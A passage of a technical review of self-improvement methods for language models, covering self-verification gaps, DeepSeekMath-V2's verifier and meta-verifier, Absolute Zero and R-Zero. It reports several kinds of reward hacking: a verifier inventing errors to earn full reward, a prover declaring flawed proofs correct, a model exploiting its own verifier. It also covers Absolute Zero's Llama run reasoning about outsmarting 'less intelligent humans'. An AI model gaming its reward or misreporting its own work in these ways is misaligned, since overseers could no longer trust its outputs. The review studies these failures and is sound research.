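
A model can learn from its own judgements only if it has a generation–verification gap, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined that gap in a way that can be measured. Let f be the model that writes answers and J(f) their average quality, such as the share that are correct. A judge g gives answer y to problem x a score û_g(x, y), and a function w converts the score into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers above some threshold and 0 for the rest. Reweighting the original answers gives a new distribution:

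$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

The gap is the improvement in average quality:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

If f and g are the same model, this is the gap for self-improvement. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, and when judging them, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted answers are correct, which is a gap of 24 percentage points above the original 40%. If the model accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero, however confident its assessments sound. Training on the accepted answers can raise the model's accuracy by the size of the gap, minus whatever it fails to learn from them.

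The gap can be measured without training the model, which rules out side effects such as learning the expected answer format. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. On school mathematics, the smallest models had zero or negative gaps with nearly every method of judging. Models also usually can't recognise the correct answer when they don't know the fact. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for Qwen-2 72B, which answered 41% correctly.

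Models don't always benefit from filtering their own answers, even when the answers are easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues also used small sudoku puzzles, which take much less work to check than to solve, but only the largest models gained anything. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26% but didn't help the 7B version, presumably because it couldn't check answers reliably.

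The gap also shrinks during training. With Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics, it fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' answers also became less varied, and Song and colleagues suspect that the judge was rejecting rare correct answers. When they had one model judge another's answers, the gap was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger writer. A fixed judge therefore becomes less useful as the writer improves.

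Judges also have biases. When Song and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often, which makes it hard to filter answers by score. However, the models were older and had not been trained specifically to judge, so the results don't show how much such training could help.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the judging of proofs

DeepSeek made judge training the centre of its method. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where a correct final answer can hide bad reasoning and many problems have no final answer at all. (A proof assistant could check proofs written in its formal language, but these were not.)

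The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the mathematics website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts made the first judgements, scoring a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. A second model, the proof verifier, then learned to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, provided the assessment followed the required format.

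This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a special case, the verifier can overlook the omission, invent an error in a correct step, predict 0.5 and still earn full reward. A prover that followed this criticism would try to repair the correct step instead of adding the missing case. The experts therefore scored some of the verifier's assessments as well, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier could no longer earn full reward by supporting a correct score with invented errors.

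The average quality of the verifier's assessments, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before. We would expect some rise, because the verifier's training had partly rewarded it for high scores from the meta-verifier.

The verifier next supplied the reward for training the prover. At first, the prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore required it to follow every proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format. For correctly formatted responses, the combined reward is

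$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and m is the meta-verification score for the self-assessment. The table shows the rewards when m is 1.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

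The prover gets some reward for admitting that its proof is flawed and none for claiming that a flawed proof is correct, but it gets much more for a correct proof. It therefore does best if it finds and repairs its errors before answering. However, its self-assessment counts as honest if it agrees with the verifier, so the prover gets full reward for missing an error that the verifier also misses.

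As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new scored examples. Experts first provided these with help from the verifier's assessments, and then an automatic procedure took over. The verifier assesses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each assessment that reports a problem several times and takes a majority vote. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

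### Competition results and their cost

Mathematical experts graded the final model's best proofs for three competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

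These results took a large search for each problem. The model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its assessments, favoring critical ones, and wrote a revision for each pair, or 512 revisions in all. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 assessments, for at most 16 rounds. If every revision also received 64 assessments, one round required 32,768 of them, and 16 rounds required more than half a million. Shao and colleagues do not report how much computing the search used in total.

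The paper's comparison of single attempts is less convincing. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. But DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading, and the prover had been trained to score well with it, so the ranking could partly reflect the verifier's biases. The expert grades don't have this problem. A smaller concern with them is that all three competitions took place before the model's release, and the paper describes no screening of the training problems for overlap.

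### Does a second judge only move the circularity?

The prover's reward depends on the verifier, and the verifier's depends on the meta-verifier. By the end of training, a single DeepSeek model fills all three roles. This looks like it could be a self-confirming loop, which Chen and colleagues list among the characteristic failures of self-improvement. The objection applies only to the last two iterations, because in the early ones the chain ended with human experts.

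Shao and colleagues answer that the three tasks differ in difficulty. Confirming that a particular step is wrong is easier than finding the wrong step, and repeated attempts make finding it more likely. If a model has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in one assessment, it has a 99.9% chance of spotting it at least once in 64 independent assessments. The meta-verifier then only has to tell the real flaw from false alarms. The model can therefore use extra computing time to produce better labels than it could in a single attempt, and train on them.

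But the attempts aren't fully independent, since they all come from the same weights. If the verifier never detects some kind of error, even 64 attempts will miss it, and the procedure will label the flawed proof as perfect. Majority voting fails in the same way when a large majority of answers agree on the same wrong one.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate. The competition proofs are better evidence. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified the real defects in the others. Its judgements therefore generally agreed with those of the experts on hard problems, at least across these 24. The paper does not compare the final model with one from before the two automatic iterations, so it is unclear how much those iterations added.

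A second judge doesn't always help, either. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, added one while training Qwen3-8B to verify answers to mathematics problems. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, and it had little effect. This is only weak evidence against DeepSeek's version, because Qwen3-8B is much smaller than DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.2 had not been trained for meta-verification, but it is evidence against the idea that any capable model can serve as the second judge.

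### Self-verification without human graders

The March 2026 paper by He and colleagues, which found that training on intrinsic rewards eventually collapses, also tested self-verification. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can make 29 as 3 × 8 + 5. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one. They trained two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own yes-or-no verdicts on its answers as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies on the trajectory-level entropy reward or on whether the answer was actually correct.

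Self-verification produced clearly higher accuracy than entropy. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dropped, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own verifier. The share then recovered and settled just above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. They observed no collapse but call the evidence preliminary. That caution is fair, because the task suits checking about as well as any task can, and many rewards were still wrong. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of the two verification prompts they tried. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

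He et al. count self-verification as an external reward and argue that the reliability of an arithmetic check doesn't change as the model improves. That is true of a calculator, but in this experiment the model itself did the checking, and its reliability can change with every update. The description of the set-up also mentions a ground-truth scoring function but doesn't make clear where it was used. Presumably it was used only for the comparison run and the measurements.

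Careful prompting alone can make a model a useful judge of its own answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models tens of thousands of questions without answers and sampled eight solutions to each. Each model then checked its own solutions in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the original, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged overall correctness. Each check ran five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed every run.

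After one round of fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another mathematics competition. Averaged over two benchmarks per field, the gains were 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. The abstract's figures are twice as large because they add the two benchmarks together. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding. Filtering with a single prompt about whether each solution was correct raised mathematics accuracy by 4.9 points, 3.5 less than the three-part check.

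This is some evidence against the circularity objection, because the model improved on questions outside its training set with no new answers to learn from. But Qwen3 had already been trained extensively after pretraining, and the researchers used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version to keep. They also ran only one round, so it's unclear whether the gap would close after two or three, as it did for Song and colleagues. Lee and Liang warn that the method could reinforce systematic mistakes or make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

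### Training a judge with the solution in view

Wu and Raghunathan avoid the circularity by using correct solutions during training. A model often can't find the flaw in an attempt on its own but can when it compares the attempt with a correct solution, so one copy of the model gets the solution and acts as teacher. Another copy gets only the attempt and learns to reproduce the teacher's criticism. It is also rewarded for accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. After training, this second copy verifies answers without solutions.

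One test used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time. The model wrote an answer, received criticism and tried again, for up to 20 rounds. An untrained verifier's scores kept rising but accuracy did not, an example of the self-confirming loop. Final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest science questions, the trained verifier achieved 21.0%, compared with 2.1% for an untrained one.

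Wu and Raghunathan then trained the answering model inside this loop, rewarding it when its final answer matched the known correct one. They started with a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its first-attempt accuracy without a verifier, averaged over two sets of problems, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%, while continuing the ordinary training brought no gain.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on the trained verifier. First-attempt accuracy still reached 29.8% when the model criticised its own attempts without any reference solutions. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism. Even without reference solutions, the reward still depended on whether each final answer was correct, so a wrong criticism could waste an attempt but couldn't make a wrong answer count as correct.

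## Absolute Zero: self-posed coding tasks checked by running them

Nearly all the methods so far train on problems that people wrote or collected. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own problems and ran Python code to get the answers. To pose 17 × 24, the model could write a program that multiplies two numbers and choose 17 and 24 as the input. Running the program gives 408, which serves as the label.

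Zhao and colleagues introduced the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) in May 2025. A single language model acts as both proposer, which writes tasks, and solver, which answers them, and training improves it in both roles. They worried that experts could not keep writing enough good problems, and that a model that surpassed people might eventually learn little from problems written by humans.

### One program, three tasks

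Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the proposer writes this program, which multiplies each number in a list by its position and adds up the results:

```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for position, x in enumerate(xs, start=1):
        total += position * x
    return total
```

It also chooses the input [4, 1, 3]. Python runs the program and returns 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 15. The solver then sees part of this material and has to supply the rest.

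| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [4, 1, 3] | The output | Compares the answer with 15 |
| Abduction | The program and 15 | An input | Runs the program on the answer and compares the result with 15 |
| Induction | Several input–output pairs and a hint | A program | Runs the new program on hidden inputs |

Deduction requires the model to trace the program step by step. Abduction usually takes trial and error and can have many correct answers. Here, [4, 1, 3], [15] and [1, 7] all produce 15, so the Python check accepts any input that does.

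For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs for it, along with a hint such as "the position of each number matters". In an example from Zhao and colleagues, it writes ten inputs, and Python computes the outputs. The solver sees five of the input-output pairs and must write a program that also works on the other five, so it can't just list the five known answers. The hint is necessary because infinitely many programs fit any five pairs.

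### The learnability reward

A proposer rewarded only for valid tasks could write endless trivial ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore reward it for tasks that the solver can learn from. The current model attempts each proposed task eight times, and if r̄ is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

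A task with two successes in eight attempts earns 0.75, and one with six earns 0.25. A task with zero or eight successes earns nothing, because it is too hard or too easy for the solver. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learnability as a common basis for proposer rewards.

Zhao and colleagues say that their reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty. The formula actually gives the most, 0.875, to a task that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. On average, though, their description is about right, because a very hard task usually gets no successes and earns nothing. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the average reward is

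$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The average reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver gets a task right about 26% of the time. It falls to 0.29 for tasks the solver gets right 5% of the time and to 0.50 for tasks it gets right half the time.

### Seeding, filters and buffers

AZR starts with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The base model uses this example to write more tasks until it has four times as many as one batch requires. Its weights don't change during this stage. Zhao and colleagues say the base model could have started without any example.

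Each proposal then has to pass three checks:

- Python must be able to run the program and get a result.
- The program must not use any module on a list of forbidden ones, which includes modules that generate random numbers, read the clock or start other processes.
- The program must return the same output when Python runs it twice.

The last check is there because a correct prediction could otherwise differ from the stored output. Running a program twice doesn't prove that it always returns the same output. A program that gave a different answer one time in a hundred would still pass about 98% of the time.

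Valid tasks go into a buffer for their type, whether or not they earn a reward. When the model proposes a deduction or abduction task, the prompt includes six earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. The buffers also supply the programs for induction tasks and fill gaps in the solver's batch when too few new proposals are valid.

### The joint update

Each update uses 64 responses for each combination of role and task type, or 384 in total. A correct solution earns 1, a wrong but well-formatted one earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1. Proposals that fail the checks count as badly formatted.

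GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, but AZR trains on only one attempt per task and uses the eight extra attempts only to measure difficulty. It therefore compares each response with others for the same role and task type:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task,role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task,role}}}$$

Here r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Suppose deduction answers average a reward of 0.6 and induction answers average 0. With a shared average of 0.3, a typical deduction answer would score above average and a typical induction answer below it, only because the deduction tasks are easier. Using a separate average for each task type removes this bias. The results for both roles then update the same weights, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

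### Comparison with models trained on human-curated problems

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version specialised for programming. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, and averaged the scores for the two subjects. They compared AZR with models trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 human-curated problems. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

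| Model | Starting model | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| No further training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
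| AceCoder-Rule | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| AZR | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The AZR version of the Coder model scored 1.8 points higher overall than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparison model, but the two had different starting models. When AZR started from the same model as Open-Reasoner-Zero, it scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. The overall average also favours models that are good at both mathematics and coding, and most of the comparison models had trained on only one. Open-Reasoner-Zero beat both AZR models at mathematics, and AZR led the best comparison model in coding by only 0.3 points. Still, AZR used no curated problems and roughly matched models trained on thousands of them.

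The gains in mathematics are more impressive, because AZR trained only on coding tasks. Its mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points starting from the plain model and by 15.2 starting from the Coder model. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on curated coding problems. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of those models started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than AZR's 15.2.

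It is unclear how much of this gain reflects better reasoning. Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison model with random rewards, and Qwen's scores on well-known mathematics benchmarks are unreliable evidence, since the model may have seen the problems in training and almost any reward can raise its scores. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are some evidence of a real but small effect. AZR raised its mathematics score from 3.4 to 6.8 and its overall score by 3.2 points, to 19.2. Training on 8,500 curated mathematics problems raised the same model's overall score to 20.5.

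The overall gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3B Coder model to 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that AZR will benefit from further scaling. However, the trend comes entirely from mathematics, where the three models gained 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points. In coding, they gained 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6. The 14B Coder model also started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B, so it had more room to improve. The trend was much weaker for the plain Qwen models, which gained 7.0 points overall at 7B and about 8 at 14B.

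### Ablations and failed attempts

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the plain 7B model.

| Version of AZR | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

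In one version, the model still wrote the tasks but was trained only on solving them. This version kept 5.6 of the 7.0 points the full method gained over the base model. The learnability reward therefore seems to matter less than its prominent role in the design suggests, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training the proposer may not be the most critical part. Showing the proposer earlier tasks made more difference, possibly because it made the new tasks more varied. Training on deduction tasks alone kept half the gain.

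Several attempts to make the tasks harder or more varied failed. When Zhao and colleagues asked the model for programs that built on earlier ones, it often wrote one that just returned the earlier program's result. Extra rewards for complicated or unusual programs made no significant difference, and neither did a fourth task type, in which the solver predicted what error a program would cause. Starting with human-written programs from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises, gave better coding scores at first, but they levelled off at about the same point as in ordinary AZR, and mathematics scores were lower.

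Removing comments from the programs also made performance worse. Zhao and colleagues had expected the removal to make the tasks usefully harder, because comments often explain what a program does. They suggest that some tasks were impossible to solve without the comments. Performance fell again when they removed global variables, which sometimes gave away the answer to abduction tasks. They kept both comments and global variables in the final version, so some training tasks may contain their own answers. Python can't detect this because it checks only whether an answer is correct.

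### The Llama model's "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Llama run, while reasoning about a new task, the model planned an absurdly convoluted program and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several worrying passages from the Llama model. They conclude that AZR needs fewer people to write tasks but still needs human oversight. They acknowledge that they didn't address how to manage such a system safely, and they call for research on training methods that take safety into account.

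The passage is less alarming in context. The proposer is told to write a program whose output is hard to predict, as an IQ test for a "test subject", and its reward is higher when the solver fails more often. The model may have been restating its assignment melodramatically. But it wasn't told to outsmart less intelligent humans, and a reward based on running code doesn't discourage such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often these passages occurred or whether they affected the model's behaviour elsewhere.

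### Later tests and replications

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used the AZR code to study the 3B and 7B Coder models. With few attempts per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests AZR mostly sharpens abilities the model already has.

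Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that AZR can't find solutions to which the base model assigns zero probability. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the limit applies to solutions that sampling is unlikely to find.

Their other measurements support parts of Zhao and colleagues' account. The proposer's questions became harder during training, and the trained 7B model wrote longer answers to the harder ones. But the model's responses became less varied, though this happened more slowly when the proposer was not trained. Changing the reward to favour tasks with a 50% success rate, as the later method R-Zero does, lowered final validation accuracy by 2%.

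The most informative follow-up, *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), independently varied Python's two jobs, filtering the tasks and grading the answers, while training Qwen3-4B-Base on deduction tasks. The filter accepted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter on, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71% when Python graded the answers, and to 67% when each answer's reward was the share of the model's other answers that agreed with it. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 1% under both kinds of grading.

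Grading by running the code failed without the filter because the proposer wrote programs whose outputs depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals or on the changing order of stored items, so Python's answers to those tasks were no longer useful for grading. When agreement determined the reward, the model learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right.

To confirm this explanation, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid expression has exactly one result. Without the filter, models graded on true answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those graded on agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Ambiguous programs therefore explain the failure when Python does the grading, but grading on agreement can fail even when every task has one correct answer.

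The filter also has to be fairly strict. In runs graded on agreement, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the proposals that should have failed. Letting through 20% left accuracy on deduction tasks at 65%, but letting through 40% reduced it to 0.4%. Even then, an average over several kinds of test stayed near its starting value, so it did not show the collapse.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability under every reward they tested. Their results show this only for runs of up to 700 steps, and the most stable majority-voting run by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to collapse. Unlike AZR's proposer reward, the one Pu and colleagues describe doesn't drop to zero for tasks that the solver never gets right. It is highest for impossible tasks, which may have made training without the filter more fragile than it would be in AZR.

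Even with the filter, the model ran out of useful tasks. In the run where Python did all the grading, learning was fast for the first 160 steps, slowed as the solver reused old tasks, and stopped after about 440 steps. In filtered runs graded on agreement, fewer than 1% of proposed tasks entered the training pool late in training. Pu and colleagues blame the shortage of tasks at the right difficulty and suggest, among other remedies, periodically adding problems from outside.

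Ordinary training on code can also become unstable, even with reliable grading. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, although the reward depended on a real check.

Independent replication of the original results is limited. *reproducing absolute zero* (Wingard) describes a five-day attempt by three participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They used a 3B model and replaced general Python programs with one narrow family of number problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 rounds, but the model kept formatting its responses incorrectly. The proposer learned the required format only around step 180, and until then the solver mostly practised on problems the team had generated in advance. The gain is therefore poor evidence that self-posed tasks work. AZR remains a common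 baseline, and *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (October 2026) includes it as one of seven.

### What "zero data" means here

AZR writes the individual tasks and gets their answers without human labels. People still supply the following:

- The pretrained model, with everything it learned from human text and code.
- The three task types, along with detailed instructions for writing and solving them.
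- The Python interpreter, which determines the correct answers.
- The filters that decide which programs count as valid tasks.
- The training algorithm, including the learnability reward, the settings and the number of steps.
- The benchmarks that show whether the model has improved.

In their original abstract, Zhao and colleagues wrote that their method uses no "external data". They made this slightly more precise in the abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, where they wrote that it uses no "external human or distillation data" (distillation is training on another model's outputs). Both descriptions apply only to training after pretraining.

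## R-Zero: self-posed problems with no outside check

Absolute Zero needs Python to compute the answers, so it can only pose tasks that a program can run. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) drops Python. Its model writes competition-style mathematics problems and labels each one by majority vote among its own attempts. Nothing outside the model checks whether a problem makes sense or whether its label is right.

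R-Zero separately trains two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. In each round, the Challenger gets five updates while the Solver's weights stay fixed. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, a filter discards the unsuitable ones, and the Solver gets fifteen updates on the rest. The Challenger is prompted to write a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve and to give its answer, but the Solver trains on the answer chosen by vote instead.

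### The 50% target

To measure how hard a problem is, the Solver attempts it ten times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when all of them do. The table compares it with Absolute Zero's learnability reward, using eight attempts for both.

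| Attempts that count as successes | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Absolute Zero gives three times as much reward for a task with two successes as for one with six, while R-Zero rewards both equally. Absolute Zero also counts an answer as a success only if Python confirms it, whereas R-Zero counts any answer that agrees with the vote. Huang and colleagues call p̂ the Solver's accuracy, although no correct answer enters the calculation. The Challenger gets full reward for an ambiguous problem if half the answers follow one reading and half follow another.

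R-Zero justifies the 50% target with a theorem about how much the Solver still has to learn from a problem. The Solver's distance from the best possible policy is at least p̂(1 − p̂)/2β², where β is a fixed setting, and this bound is highest when p̂ is one half. The best policy here is the one that earns the most reward, and R-Zero rewards agreement with the vote. The theorem therefore identifies problems that can change the Solver a lot, but not necessarily for the better. When p̂ drops from 50% to 25%, the bound falls by only a quarter while the reward for posing the problem falls by half, so the theorem supports the target but not the exact reward formula.

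### The repetition penalty and the filter

With this reward alone, the Challenger could write one good problem over and over. Huang and colleagues therefore compare all the problems in a batch using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, and group the similar ones. Each problem loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{uncertainty}} - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

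Here |C| is the size of the group and B is the size of the batch. In a batch of 128 problems, each problem in a group of 32 near-copies has its reward reduced by 0.25. Badly formatted problems get a reward of 0.

The filter then keeps a problem for the Solver only if between three and seven of the ten attempts match the most common answer. More than seven means the problem is too easy. Fewer than three usually means that it is too hard or badly posed, or that the label is unreliable. Without the filter, training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's general reasoning average from 26.3 to only 26.7, compared with 31.2 with the filter. The filter made less difference in mathematics, where the average after training was 47.4 without it and 49.1 with it. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average by 3.3 points and the general reasoning average by 2.4.

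### Results by model and round

Huang and colleagues averaged scores over seven mathematics benchmarks and three general-reasoning benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the mathematics average followed by the general-reasoning average. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra pretraining.

| Starting model | No training | R-Zero without Challenger training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
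| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 / 26.3 | 45.0 / 28.5 | 49.9 / 31.2 | 46.4 / 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 / 32.0 | 52.1 / 31.3 | 53.7 / 34.5 | 52.7 / 34.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 / 7.5 | 27.5 / 10.0 | 29.3 / 11.1 | 27.2 / 16.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 / 11.7 | 37.0 / 21.3 | 38.5 / 23.0 | 36.6 / 18.4 |

R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics on all four models, which is surprising because R-Zero has no outside checker. But R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of running code. Training the Challenger accounted for about two-thirds of the mathematics gain on the 4B Qwen model and about a third on the 8B model.

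R-Zero's abstract reports gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, but the table gives 7.36 and 4.81. The mathematics figures differ because the paper reports two slightly different scores for the same model after three rounds. The abstract's general-reasoning figure is probably too high. The paper gives both 50.58 and 37.38 as the starting score on MMLU-Pro, one of the three benchmarks. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) later measured 51.70 for Qwen3-4B-Base, which supports the higher starting score and therefore a smaller gain.

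Chu and colleagues also trained the 4B model with R-Zero, and its mathematics average rose by 4.1 points, so the effect replicates but is smaller. The usual doubt about Qwen models and familiar mathematics benchmarks also applies here. In the original results, the 4B model gained more than 11 points each on MATH-500, AMC and Minerva, but its score fell from 10.3 to 9.6 on AIME 2025, the newest of the seven benchmarks. The OctoThinker models gained only two or three points in mathematics.

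The general-reasoning gains don't seem to depend on math practice problems. When Huang and colleagues let the Challenger write questions on any subject, the 8B model's averages rose by about another half point in both categories, and the 4B model's averages hardly changed.

### Label accuracy over the rounds

Huang and colleagues measured how often the vote was right on 200 problems from each round, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check, with 500 problems and Google's Gemini as the reference, gave lower figures and a steeper fall. The table shows those figures for Qwen3-4B-Base next to its mathematics scores.

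| Round | Mathematics average | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The first round produced more than four-fifths of the three-round gain, and the fourth round undid a good part of that gain. Smaller models peaked earlier, the 0.6B model after one round and the 1.7B after two. All three models were still well above where they started after four rounds, so "collapse", the term Huang and colleagues use, is too strong. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in another method that reuses the model's pseudo-labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds, and further rounds added little or made it worse.

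The labels get worse because the problems get harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round Solver got 59% of the first round's problems right, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. The Challenger's reward makes the problems harder because it keeps agreement among the Solver's answers near 50%. Training on votes makes those answers agree more often (the sharpening described earlier), so problems that used to split the vote no longer do, and the Challenger has to find harder ones. On those, an answer with half the votes is less likely to be right, and nothing in the training keeps correctness from falling.

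A wrong label also does more damage here than it usually did in TTRL. Wrong answers in TTRL were so scattered that most rewards were still right by luck, but R-Zero's filter removes problems with scattered answers. Suppose ten attempts at 17 × 24 give 308 five times, 408 three times and two other answers once each. The Challenger earns full reward for this problem, and the filter accepts it. The Solver then gets a reward for each of the five 308s and none for the three correct answers of 408, so eight of the ten rewards are wrong.

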